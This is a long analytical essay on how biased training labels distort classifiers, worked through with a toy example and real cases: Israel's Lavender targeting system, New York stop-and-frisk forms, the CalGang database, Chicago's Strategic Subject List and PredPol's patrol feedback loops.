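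The classifier ranks all 1,050 phone changers first. That group includes every seed, but 90.5% of the people in it are not members, and 400 members rank last. The agency already knew about the 50 seeds, so it gains 1,000 new names, of which 50 are members. That is a precision of 5%, compared with 4.5% from picking unlisted residents at random.

The usual test would not reveal the problem. If the developer trains on 40 seeds and holds back the other ten, the classifier finds all ten, so its detection rate appears to be 100% when the true rate is 20%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that testing on listed and unlisted people gives biased results, which developers can correct if they know the base rate. Knowing that 5% of the town are members would not help correct the detection rate here, because none of the held-back seeds is a member who keeps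 the same phone.

If phone changing were the only feature, a random list would produce the same ranking, but with accurate percentages. A random list helps more when another feature predicts membership better. Suppose 400 of the people who keep their phones visit a certain storage yard every week, and 300 of them are members. A random list would include about 30 of these visitors, and the formula would correctly give each visitor a 75% chance of membership. The analysts' list includes none, so the classifier ranks these visitors at the bottom even though they are the best suspects in town.

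Some newer methods try to correct for a biased list. *PUe* (2026) describes weighting each listed person by 1/e, where e is the chance that analysts would have listed a member with those features. If the list had 45 phone changers and five other members, e would be 45% for phone changers and 1.25% for the rest. Each of the five would then count as 80 people, which restores the correct total of 400. But to calculate e, the developer would have to know how many members of each kind exist, which is what the agency is trying to find out. Software can estimate e from the data, though *PUe* warns that the estimates can end up near 1 for listed people and near 0 for everyone else. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* makes a different assumption about how positives get their labels. No weighting can correct the original list of 50 phone changers, because it includes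 none of the other 400 members.

An auditor needs a record of how each name got onto the list. If analysts found nearly everyone on it through one cue, an auditor can't use the list to estimate how common that cue is among all members of the group. Comparing the list with members identified another way, such as through a captured payroll, would give a better idea.

### Unit 8200's method

In February 2023 an officer identified as Colonel Yoav described a system of this kind at Tel Aviv University. He headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the system starts from "a list of previously incriminated people" to find dangerous people. In the steps quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the unit takes its original subgroups, works out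 their close circle of personal connections, calculates relevant features, ranks the results, sets thresholds and uses officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

Human Rights Watch, which analysed the presentation, identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning and says it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This criticism is too harsh for the technique in general, which works when the list is a fair sample. But it is a reasonable worry about a list of "previously incriminated" people, because who gets incriminated depends on what earlier analysts looked for and whom they could watch.

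The colonel said that new digital methods had helped produce 200 targets during the ten-day Gaza war of May 2021, and mentioned Hamas missile and anti-tank commanders among the successes. Neither report gives the number of mistakes among the 200. The colonel also said that the unit updated its systems 150 times in those ten days, an average of 15 times a day. Test results from one day may not apply to the next day's version, so an audit would have to establish which version produced each flag.

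The phone cue comes from a separate source, *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel. He described a "target machine" and gave examples of features that could raise a person's rating, including changing phones every few months, changing addresses frequently, and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The book does not mention the Lavender system, and no public document lists Lavender's features. It is documented that Unit 8200 used a seed list and that its commander considered phone changes a useful sign, but it is only an inference that a deployed system learned the phone rule from its seed list.

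If a classifier did rely on phone changes, war would have made that rule less reliable. An intelligence source later said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in wartime because they lose them or lend them to relatives. In the imaginary town, if fighting raised the number of phone changers from 1,050 to 6,000, a classifier trained in peacetime would flag nearly six times as many people.

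### Lavender, as officers described it

The main account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the system learned the characteristics of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

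The army wanted Lavender mainly for finding junior operatives. A senior officer, "B.", said nobody knew who they were because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. In earlier wars, officers had built individual cases against a few dozen senior commanders. If the training list came largely from such files, its members were probably more senior and easier to track than the people the system had to find. Elkan and Noto's random-sample assumption would then fail for a reason unrelated to phones.

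Their other assumption, that everyone on the list is a member, also seems to have been false. A source who worked with the data science team said that the developers used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. These rescue workers are employed by the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The source mainly worried that the classifier would learn a civilian pattern of communication and then find it in other civilians.

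Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 300 civil defence workers, and a list of 50 suspects contains 40 real members and ten of these workers. If the workers share a recognisable pattern of calls, the classifier learns that 3.3% of people with this pattern are on the list, compared with 0.4% of everyone else. Unless other features change the scores, all 300 workers will score about eight times as high as other residents, even though four-fifths of the list was correct.

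B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked "at a lower threshold". Elsewhere he said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. These may be two different changes. Lowering the threshold accepts people further down the same ranking. Changing the definition in the training data changes the ranking itself, so civil defence workers can end up near the top, and raising the threshold again will not remove them. An auditor would need to know when each kind of change was made.

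The sources' accounts don't fully agree. They said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. But another source, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. If both are right, few of those strikes came after officers got that permission. A third source said the target list grew a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, to include everyone Lavender had marked. The number of people killed because of a Lavender rating is unknown.

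### What the 10% was measured against

The permission came after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found the system 90% accurate at identifying "affiliation with Hamas". The often-quoted 10% error rate comes from this check.

Because the staff sampled only people the system had selected, the 90% is its precision, the share of selected people it marked correctly. It does not show how many militants Lavender missed. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample had 300 people, the true error rate at that time could plausibly have been from about 7% to 13% due to chance alone, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

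The definition of a correct answer could matter much more. Abraham's article describes the check as testing whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but later treats the other 10% as people outside its military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police, clerks and rescue workers. If 270 of 300 people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but 60 of those were civilian employees, the labels would be 90% correct by the first standard and 70% correct by the second. Rosen, a researcher interviewed by Responsible Statecraft, warned that the margin of error could be much greater than 10%, depending on how Israel classified people as militants.

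One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary counts as an operative, and whether someone who has left does. Careful analysts could disagree, so the accuracy figure depends on who did the checking. It also depends on what evidence they used, which nobody has described publicly. If they looked at the same calls and contacts that produced the rating, they were mostly testing whether the classifier had learned their own way of judging people.

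The result also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose a high threshold selects 20,000 people, 90% of whom are militants, and a lower one adds 17,000 people, only 60% of whom are militants. The full list then has 8,800 errors among 37,000 names, or 24%, even though the original test was accurate.

Even when the name on the list is correct, the army can strike the wrong person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home. Checking whether the original owner belonged to Hamas would not catch this, especially if he gave the phone away after the check.

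### Rules and practice

The Israeli military rejects this account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces, 2024; updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It says a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. Under the military's procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

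The IDF went further in its reply to The Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the colonel's talk, in which he described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. Both could be true if the military had stopped using that tool, or if it does not count a ranking as a prediction. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another built on the same technology, which is an informed inference rather than a confirmation.

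The two accounts of human review differ partly because the military cites what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. The officers said that for junior targets they only had to check that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, often listening to a voice, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the law journal blog Opinio Juris, sets the two accounts side by side, but choosing between them would require records of how long reviewers spent and what they opened.

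Outsiders have no such records. Human Rights Watch says it could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence, and that without access to Lavender, nobody can fully know which data raise a person's score. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that people should not jump to conclusions when the military had given no independent access to its system.

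### When an approval becomes a label

When an officer approves a flag, that approval can become a training example. The colonel said in the talk that Unit 8200 used officers' feedback to improve its 2021 tool, but neither report of the talk describes the form of that feedback. None of the public accounts described here establishes that Lavender was retrained on approvals. The risk is easiest to see in the imaginary town.

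The classifier has produced 1,000 new names, 50 of them members. If officers investigate each one properly, they will confirm the 50 and reject the other 950. The next classifier will learn from these rejections that most people who change phones are innocent, but it will still have no information about the members who keep their phones.

Now suppose the officers check only whether each person is male. All the members are men, and so are half of the 950 non-members. The officers approve 525 people, of whom 50 are members, and add them to the 50 seeds. The list grows from 50 names to 575, and the share of real members on it falls from 100% to 17%. Every man in town who often changes phones is now on the list, so the next classifier will give such men a raw score of 100%, up from 4.8%, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

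The rising approval rate makes this look like progress. Officers approved 52.5% of the new names in the first round. In a second town with the same makeup, the retrained classifier flags only the male phone changers, and the officers approve all of them. NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* includes a military statement about the Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings as targets. The statement says the goal is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match is reassuring only if the person made the identification independently.

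Auditors can test whether approvals contain information by adding randomly chosen people to the review queue without telling the officers, after making sure that no approval can lead to a strike. If the officers approve random men as often as flagged men, the approvals are worthless as labels. Rejections can also be worthless. In the example, officers reject people only for being women, so a classifier trained on those rejections will learn nothing about innocent men.

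Two sources gave reasons to rely on the software despite such problems. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. Anger can distort a person's judgement, and a classifier does not get angry. But officers still chose the training list, the definition and the threshold, and B. also described commanders shouting for more targets.

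### Would a classifier without errors prevent the harm?

Some critics think the argument about error rates misses the main problem. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak make this case in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). In its strongest form, the claim would be that civilians would be harmed even if Lavender never mislabelled anyone.

Abraham's sources supply the figures for a test. They said that during the first weeks the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and that it usually struck targets at home. One officer gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. If 1,000 strikes hit such houses and kill everyone inside, the results are:

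| Precision of the flags | Civilians killed | Civilians killed if the army drops the wrong flags | Civilians killed if it replaces them with real members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 10,100 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 10,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

When 90% of the flags are right, replacing every wrong name with a real member prevents only 1% of the civilian deaths. Removing the wrong names without replacing them prevents 11%, because the people living with those wrongly flagged also survive. When only half the flags are right, removing the wrong names prevents more than half of the deaths. The critics are right about a force that always finds another target, but errors matter a great deal if the force would make fewer strikes without them.

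The officers describe lowering the threshold when they ran out of names, which suggests that the army was closer to the first case. B. said that when the casualty limit fell from 15 to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because the army could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. Better labels would not have restricted attacks in this way. The military denies that it applied fixed numbers and says it assesses the expected harm separately for each strike.

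The argument also depends on what counts as an error. If the training data define a civil defence worker as an operative, a classifier that marks him as one is correct by that definition. Omand thought that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. That explanation fits a broad definition or a permissive casualty limit, but it fits less well when a phone has changed hands, because the rule may be sound and the data wrong.

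Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, adds that AI generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The claim about speed fits the officers' descriptions, because building individual cases had worked only for short lists. Measuring the effect, though, would require knowing how many homes the army would have bombed without the software. One officer said the army also destroyed evacuated high-rises for "deterrence", which required no rating of the residents.

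Casualty totals can't show how accurate the labels were. According to Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, Israeli military data indicate that 83% of the Palestinians Israel's forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. That figure covers every kind of attack, not only strikes on people Lavender had marked. In the example of one operative and ten civilians killed in each house, 91% of the dead would be civilians even if every flag were correct.

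## Checking labels taken from police records

Some police forces have required officers to write down their reasons for acting, and a few have opened those records to outsiders. If a record also includes what the officer then found, outsiders can calculate how well the reason predicted the result. They can't do this for the Israeli military's target lists, because nobody outside the military can look up why an officer approved a name.

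### New York's tick boxes

A US police officer may briefly stop someone on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, which requires more than a hunch, and may pat down the person's outer clothing if the officer suspects a weapon. In New York, officers recorded each stop on a form called the UF-250. The copy in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) has boxes for the reasons, including "furtive movements" and "suspicious bulge/object", with an instruction to check at least one. A second viewer could look for a bulge, but "furtive" is already a judgement about why the person moved.

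In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) analysed 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012. They focused on the 760,502 in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon, because the stop form recorded whether the officer found one. In 2011 and 2012, about 3% of these stops turned up a weapon. Most of the weapons were knives, and roughly a tenth were guns.

To estimate the chance of finding a weapon at each stop, the researchers used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact and converts the total into a probability. The facts included the ticked boxes, the time and place, the person's age, sex, race and build, and how often nearby stops had found weapons the year before. With all the pairwise combinations, the model had 7,705 variables. The researchers trained it on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 from the next two years.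 Given one stop that found a weapon and one that did not, the model ranked the first higher 83% of the time, and its percentages closely matched the actual rates. In 43% of the test stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was below 1%.

If a developer had used the stop itself as a label for "suspicious person", officers would have found no weapon on about 97% of the people with that label.

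### Which boxes predicted a weapon

Goel and colleagues also built a simpler model from 18 named reasons on the form, the precinct, and the type of location (public housing, public transport or elsewhere). Five reasons received positive weights. Each weight gives a multiplier for the odds of finding a weapon, like the ratio calculated earlier for the white Corolla. The last column applies this multiplier to a stop that would otherwise have a 2% chance of finding one.

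| Box | Weight | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a find, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 2.6 | 13.5 | 22% |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Suspicious bulge | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| Ongoing investigation | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| Witness report | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| The other 13, including furtive movements | 0 | 1 | 2% |

The researchers did not allow weights below zero. When they lifted that restriction, several reasons had negative weights, meaning that officers who ticked them found fewer weapons than the rest of the model would predict.

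The "high crime area" box also had zero weight, at least once the model included the precinct. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, the 2013 court case about these stops, an analysis treated "furtive movements" as insufficient grounds on its own but sufficient in combination with "high crime area". Two boxes that added nothing to the prediction could therefore justify a stop together. The analysis found 5% of all stops unreasonable, which the judge considered too low.

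Furtive movements may still help predict who is carrying a weapon even if their weight is zero. The form required at least one tick, so every stop without that box ticked had some other reason. Suppose 1% of ordinary passers-by carry a weapon, compared with 2% of people who move furtively and 4% of people with a visible bulge. If officers stop only the last two groups, furtive movement will be linked to a lower chance of carrying a weapon among the people stopped, even though that chance is twice as high as for ordinary passers-by. Measuring the cue properly would require data on people whom officers saw but did not stop.

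The weight for "suspicious object" may also be too high. Officers filled in the form after the stop, when they knew the result, and an officer who had just found a knife could confidently tick that box. Goel and colleagues mention evidence that officers followed "scripts of suspicion" when justifying stops on paper. An auditor should therefore look for reasons that officers recorded before the search, for example over the radio.

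The same ticked box could also mean different things in different precincts. In the busiest precincts, mostly in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, more of the useful boxes had to be ticked for a stop to have the same chance of a find as elsewhere. Either the cues predicted less there, or officers were quicker to call an object suspicious. A classifier trained on the ticks alone would treat them as equivalent across precincts.

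### A weapon found and a weapon carried

Officers frisked 56% of people across all kinds of stops. Someone they did not frisk could walk away with a knife, and the form would show no weapon. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) therefore trained its weapon model only on people whom officers had frisked. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing machine-learning models, defines its label for the New York stops as whether the person "in fact possessed a weapon", but its positive examples, 3.5% of 506,283 stops, are those in which an officer found one. If such a dataset includes people nobody frisked, it labels them unarmed even though no one checked.

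No record shows what officers would have found on people they never stopped. Statisticians have methods for handling such selective labels, but these require further assumptions. Goel and colleagues avoided the problem by proposing their model only as a second check on someone an officer already wanted to stop. Officers would have found half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest scores. They would have needed to make 8% of the stops to find as many with a simpler rule that they could work out in their heads. That rule gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a bulge, and one for sights and sounds of crime.

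Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped, 3.6% of Hispanic people and 2.5% of Black people. Much of this gap came from where they made the stops. The researchers used the model to estimate the rate for white people stopped in the same circumstances as the Black people, and got 3.8%. This suggests that officers needed less evidence to stop a Black person, though it doesn't show whether the cause was prejudice or a mistaken belief about who carries weapons. The comparison may also leave out things an officer noticed but the form had no box for.

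New York cut back these stops sharply in 2013, after several court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the practice. Officers made 3,985 weapon stops in the last four months of that year, compared with 33,683 in the same period of 2012. They found weapons in 11% of the stops, up from 3%, but the total number found fell from about 1,000 to about 440. A department that values deterrence might still prefer to make more stops, and hit rates alone cannot show whether that would work as a deterrent.

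### How officers decided who was in a gang

Unlike carrying a knife, gang membership can't be confirmed or ruled out by a search. California police forces shared a database of suspected gang members, CalGang, which held more than 150,000 people in November 2015. London's police kept a comparable list, the Gangs Matrix. An agency generally had to record two of ten criteria to add someone to CalGang as a member, though an admission in a jail interview was enough by itself.

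California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) counted how often agencies used each criterion when first entering someone. The auditor also selected 100 people from four agencies' records and looked for the arrest reports or field notes behind 563 criteria entries:

| Criterion | Share of people first entered with it | Entries without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
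| Admitted being a member | 58% | 31 of 136 |
| Seen with documented gang members | 44% | 28 of 98 |
| Gang tattoos | 43% | 16 of 104 |
| Seen frequenting gang areas | 30% | 6 of 63 |
| Gang dress | 25% | 7 of 33 |
| Jail classification interview | 24% | 3 of 35 |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | 11% | 29 of 70 |
| Gang symbols or hand signs | 7% | 3 of 12 |
| Named by a reliable informant or source | 6% | 8 of 11 |
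| Named by an untested informant | 1% | 0 of 1 |

A single piece of evidence can meet two criteria. For example, a teenager who walks home through his own neighbourhood with his brother, a listed member, can meet both the second and fourth criteria. The second also depends on earlier labels, so if the brother is on the list by mistake, that mistake counts as evidence against the teenager.

The auditor found that 23% of the entries lacked support and that there was too little evidence to justify listing 13 of the 100 people. One man was recorded as having admitted gang membership at the county jail. In that interview, he had said that he was not currently a member and had asked not to share housing with the gang. The only supported entry against him was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had just left.

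Some agencies defended their entries with circular arguments. When the auditor questioned whether possessing ammunition was a gang offence, Sonoma County's administrator replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". Los Angeles had listed someone on the word of a "reliable source" who did not appear in the file, and explained that this source was the officer making the determination. Agencies had also cited arrests for gang-type offences in nine cases where the auditor could not find any arrest.

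A simple computer search found more errors. CalGang contained 42 people whose records showed them as under one year old when police added them, including 28 added for "admitting to being gang members". The rules required agencies to delete people after five years without new evidence, but more than 250 people had deletion dates more than 100 years away.

The auditor checked whether a document recorded the observation, and accepted officers' judgement that a tattoo, street or jacket was gang-related. The 13% is therefore not the share of gang labels that were false, since some people with complete paperwork may never have belonged to a gang and some real members' files may be missing. The auditor also chose the four agencies partly by location and size, so the figure can't be extended to all 150,000 people. Estimating how many labels were false would require evidence that did not come from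 the same officers.

CalGang listings were meant to help investigators find files, but they were also used to assess people. At least four appeal cases referred to CalGang in support of expert opinions on gang membership, and three agencies admitted using it to screen people for jobs or military service. Yet police told the auditor that a listing mattered little, because CalGang only pointed to other documents and its rules barred using it as evidence.

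### A model that learned the gang label

Gang labels also became training data. Seo, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information*, used Los Angeles police records from 2014 to 2016 to build a classifier that decided whether a violent crime was gang-related. The labels came from officers in the gang division, who could call a crime gang-related if there was any evidence that the suspect or victim belonged to a gang, or if its type or location fitted gang activity or it looked like a revenge attack.

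Those criteria are rules of thumb, and some concern facts a model can easily measure. A model that knows the location can learn that officers usually label shootings near a gang's territory as gang-related. It would then apply that label even to a shooting there over a private debt. Seo and colleagues acknowledge a long-running distinction between crimes that serve a gang and crimes that merely involve a member. They limited the data to homicides, robberies and aggravated assaults because they expected officers to label these more consistently.

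The written crime summaries created a more direct problem because they could include an officer's conclusion about gang membership. The paper's example describes an argument and a man swinging a bat, then adds that the suspects are members of a named gang. A model given this sentence is partly copying that conclusion. An auditor could remove such phrases, retrain the model and measure how much its score falls.

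Summaries take time to write, so the researchers designed the model to work without them. During training, it learned to generate a numerical stand-in for the summary from a few basic facts about the crime. The stand-in can help the model use those facts better, but it adds no evidence about the particular crime because it is generated from those facts alone. According to a press report reposted by The Living Library, the method cut errors by close to 30% compared with a simpler version of the same network. The report also said the researchers had not compared the model with trained officers, though such a comparison would still have measured agreement with the people who made the labels.

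In 2016, officers labelled 4,027 of the 26,162 crimes in the three categories as gang-related, or 15%. A program that labelled every crime "not gang-related" would therefore have matched the officers' labels 85% of the time, which is the baseline for judging the figures.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police started with death by homicide as their label, which is hard to get wrong. From 2012 they worked with the Illinois Institute of Technology on a Strategic Subject List of people at high risk of gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 426-name version that went to district commanders in March 2013. The model for that version used two features, the number of people arrested with the subject who later died by homicide and the number of such victims arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. Staff then adjusted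 the list using their own intelligence.

Of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year, three were on the list. They made up 0.7% of the victims and, by coincidence, 0.7% of the people listed. Saunders and colleagues calculate that someone on the list was 233 times more likely to be killed than the average resident, yet more than 99% of those listed survived the year. An officer who hears only the "233 times" figure can easily overestimate the danger.

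The police refused to choose the names at random, so the evaluators compared the people on the list with others who had similar scores and arrest histories. They found no significant difference in the risk of being killed or shot, but people on the list were about 2.9 times more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police said this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

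This result rests on nine people from the list and five from the matched comparison group, and the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture. If the result is right, the list could have helped officers find culprits, or it could have drawn their attention to people who would otherwise have gone unsuspected. A developer who used arrests as labels would record a successful prediction either way. An auditor would need evidence from the cases themselves, such as ballistics or convictions, to tell which explanation is correct.

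When the RAND evaluation appeared, Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) described it as a review of the project's first phase. The department was using version 5 by then. The list's developers had reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure should be compared with the 6.8% of people on the first list who were shot or arrested for a shooting within 12 months, not with the 0.7% who were killed. The periods still differ, and involvement may include arrests that the list made more likely.

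The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the number of people with a score had grown from the original 426 to 399,412 by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation received a score, whether or not they had a history of violence. Gunshot victims whom police had never arrested were left out, although the model was supposed to predict victims as well as offenders.

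Several features counted arrests, and the model treated each arrest as if the person had committed the crime, so a person kept the higher score even after a court acquitted them. People who received a police warning because of their score could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again. If the list led to extra arrests, those arrests could raise the next score. The use of arrests as features is documented, but it is an inference that the list raised anyone's score in this way.

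Officers also misunderstood the score. About 16% of the people with a version 5 score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95% and an intelligence officer believed it was everyone. Scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, so officers were also acting on old information. The last version no longer used gang affiliation or drug arrests as features, though removing features does not necessarily remove the bias in a label. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

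### When patrols produce the data

Other departments tried to predict places instead of people. The best-known program was PredPol, which the Los Angeles police and others used to choose where to patrol. It borrowed its mathematics from earthquake aftershocks. In the version that Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe, the expected rate of incidents in a place at time t is

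λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the place's background rate, and the sum adds a contribution for each past incident, at time tᵢ. The number θ sets the size of the contribution, and ω sets how fast it fades. The program learned from recorded incidents, which include crimes reported by residents and crimes discovered by officers on patrol. Officers can only discover crimes where they go, so the program's patrol advice affected the data it learned from.

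Ensign and colleagues modelled this process as an urn of red and black balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one district and black balls for those in another. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes another patrol there more likely.

When the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the urn need not settle on an even split of patrols. The long-run split depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other.

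For a simpler version of the process, suppose a department makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them between North and South according to the crimes its officers found in each the month before. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South.

| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes found in North | Crimes found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
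| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

In month 2 the department divides its patrols correctly, since South has 52.4% of the crime and gets 52.4% of the patrols. But South's higher count that month reflects both its slightly higher crime rate and its extra patrols, and the department attributes the whole difference to crime. The ratio of South's patrols to North's then grows by 10% every month. By month 25, the department records eleven times as much crime in South as in North, even though every record could be accurate.

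The remedy is to divide the number of crimes found in each district by the number of patrols sent there. In month 13, officers found 24 crimes in 242 patrols in North and 83 crimes in 758 patrols in South, which gives the true rates of 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records at random before they reach the program. If a district receives 90% of the patrols, their method drops 90% of the crimes discovered there. An auditor therefore needs the patrol logs as well as the crime records. The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts and equally willing to record it.

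Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they come from both districts, wherever officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 daily drug incidents for two areas of Oakland, California, so the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. If the urn contains only crimes that officers discover, the first area ends up with 100%. If discovered and reported crimes count equally, their formula gives it about 60%, which is still too high but much closer. An auditor should ask what share of the records came from residents, and whether people in both areas are equally likely to call the police.

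### Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016). To estimate drug crime without relying on the police, they used public health data to build an artificial population of likely drug users. They then ran PredPol's method on Oakland's police records and simulated what would happen if officers followed its predictions. As Ensign and colleagues describe it, the program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

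The simulation shows that the method can behave this way when it learns from crimes that patrols discover, but not that this happened in Oakland, where the program was only simulated. Drug offences are also an unfavourable case, since buyers and sellers rarely call the police, while people whose cars are stolen often do. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's method, its patrol shares varied widely between runs instead of settling on a single district as the urn did.

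Supporters of the software could cite a field trial in Los Angeles, in which police made extra patrols in small areas chosen either by the program or by crime analysts. According to Saunders and colleagues' summary of the trial's first report, which the software's developers co-authored in 2015, the program predicted crime better than the analysts did, and patrols in the areas it chose reduced crime more. Another trial tested predictions for city blocks and found no reduction in property crime compared with using ordinary maps of crime hot spots.

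In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler used the Los Angeles trial to test for ethnic bias. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between patrols guided by the program and patrols guided by analysts. Because the trial used random assignment, this is good evidence that switching from analysts to the program did not cause a large, immediate change in who was arrested.

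The Los Angeles trial is weaker evidence that either method was fair, and its results don't contradict the Oakland simulation. The analysts also worked from police records, so if those records overstated crime in one neighbourhood, both methods could have sent too many officers there and produced the same mix of arrests. The trial was also poorly suited to detect a slow feedback loop. In the run above, South's share of patrols had risen only from 50% to 55% by the third month. And if arrests from both kinds of patrol go into the same database, neither group's results show what would happen if the software alone directed patrols.

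### What replaced these systems

Los Angeles police gave up PredPol and CalGang in 2020. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Parts of its business went to SoundThinking, which was still selling patrol-planning software called ResourceRouter in 2025. The European Union has banned some forms of crime prediction about individuals. A department that buys a newer product may still train it on the old records, so an auditor should ask where the incident data came from as well as which program is running.

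Stops and frisks also continue in many US cities. From 2019 to 2023, stop rates differed between cities by a factor of almost 100, far more than differences in crime or the number of police would explain. In each of those cities, officers found guns in 10% of frisks or fewer. Where frisks became rarer, officers found guns in a larger share of them, but the share in which they found drugs and other contraband hardly changed.

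## Checking labels taken from border and airport screening

Police records can't show what officers would have found on people they never stopped. Airports can collect this kind of information because every passenger goes through a checkpoint and staff may search any of them. If staff search some passengers at random as well as those a rule picks out, they can compare the two groups to see whether the rule predicts anything.

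Labels in screening have four main origins, and users tend to read more into each label than it records:

| Origin of the label | Case | What it records | What users take it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' points | SPOT, at US airports | An officer noticed enough signs from a list | The passenger may intend harm |
| Acted lies | iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project | A researcher asked a volunteer to lie | The traveller is lying |
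| Past refusals | The UK's visa "streaming" tool | Officials refused earlier applicants | Similar applicants are a risk |
| Written risk rules | ETIAS, for visitors to Europe; the US Border Patrol's journey flags | A person's details or route match a profile | The person deserves suspicion |

### Points for looking nervous

In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012 SPOT had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had cost some $900 million since 2007. *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes SPOT's procedure.

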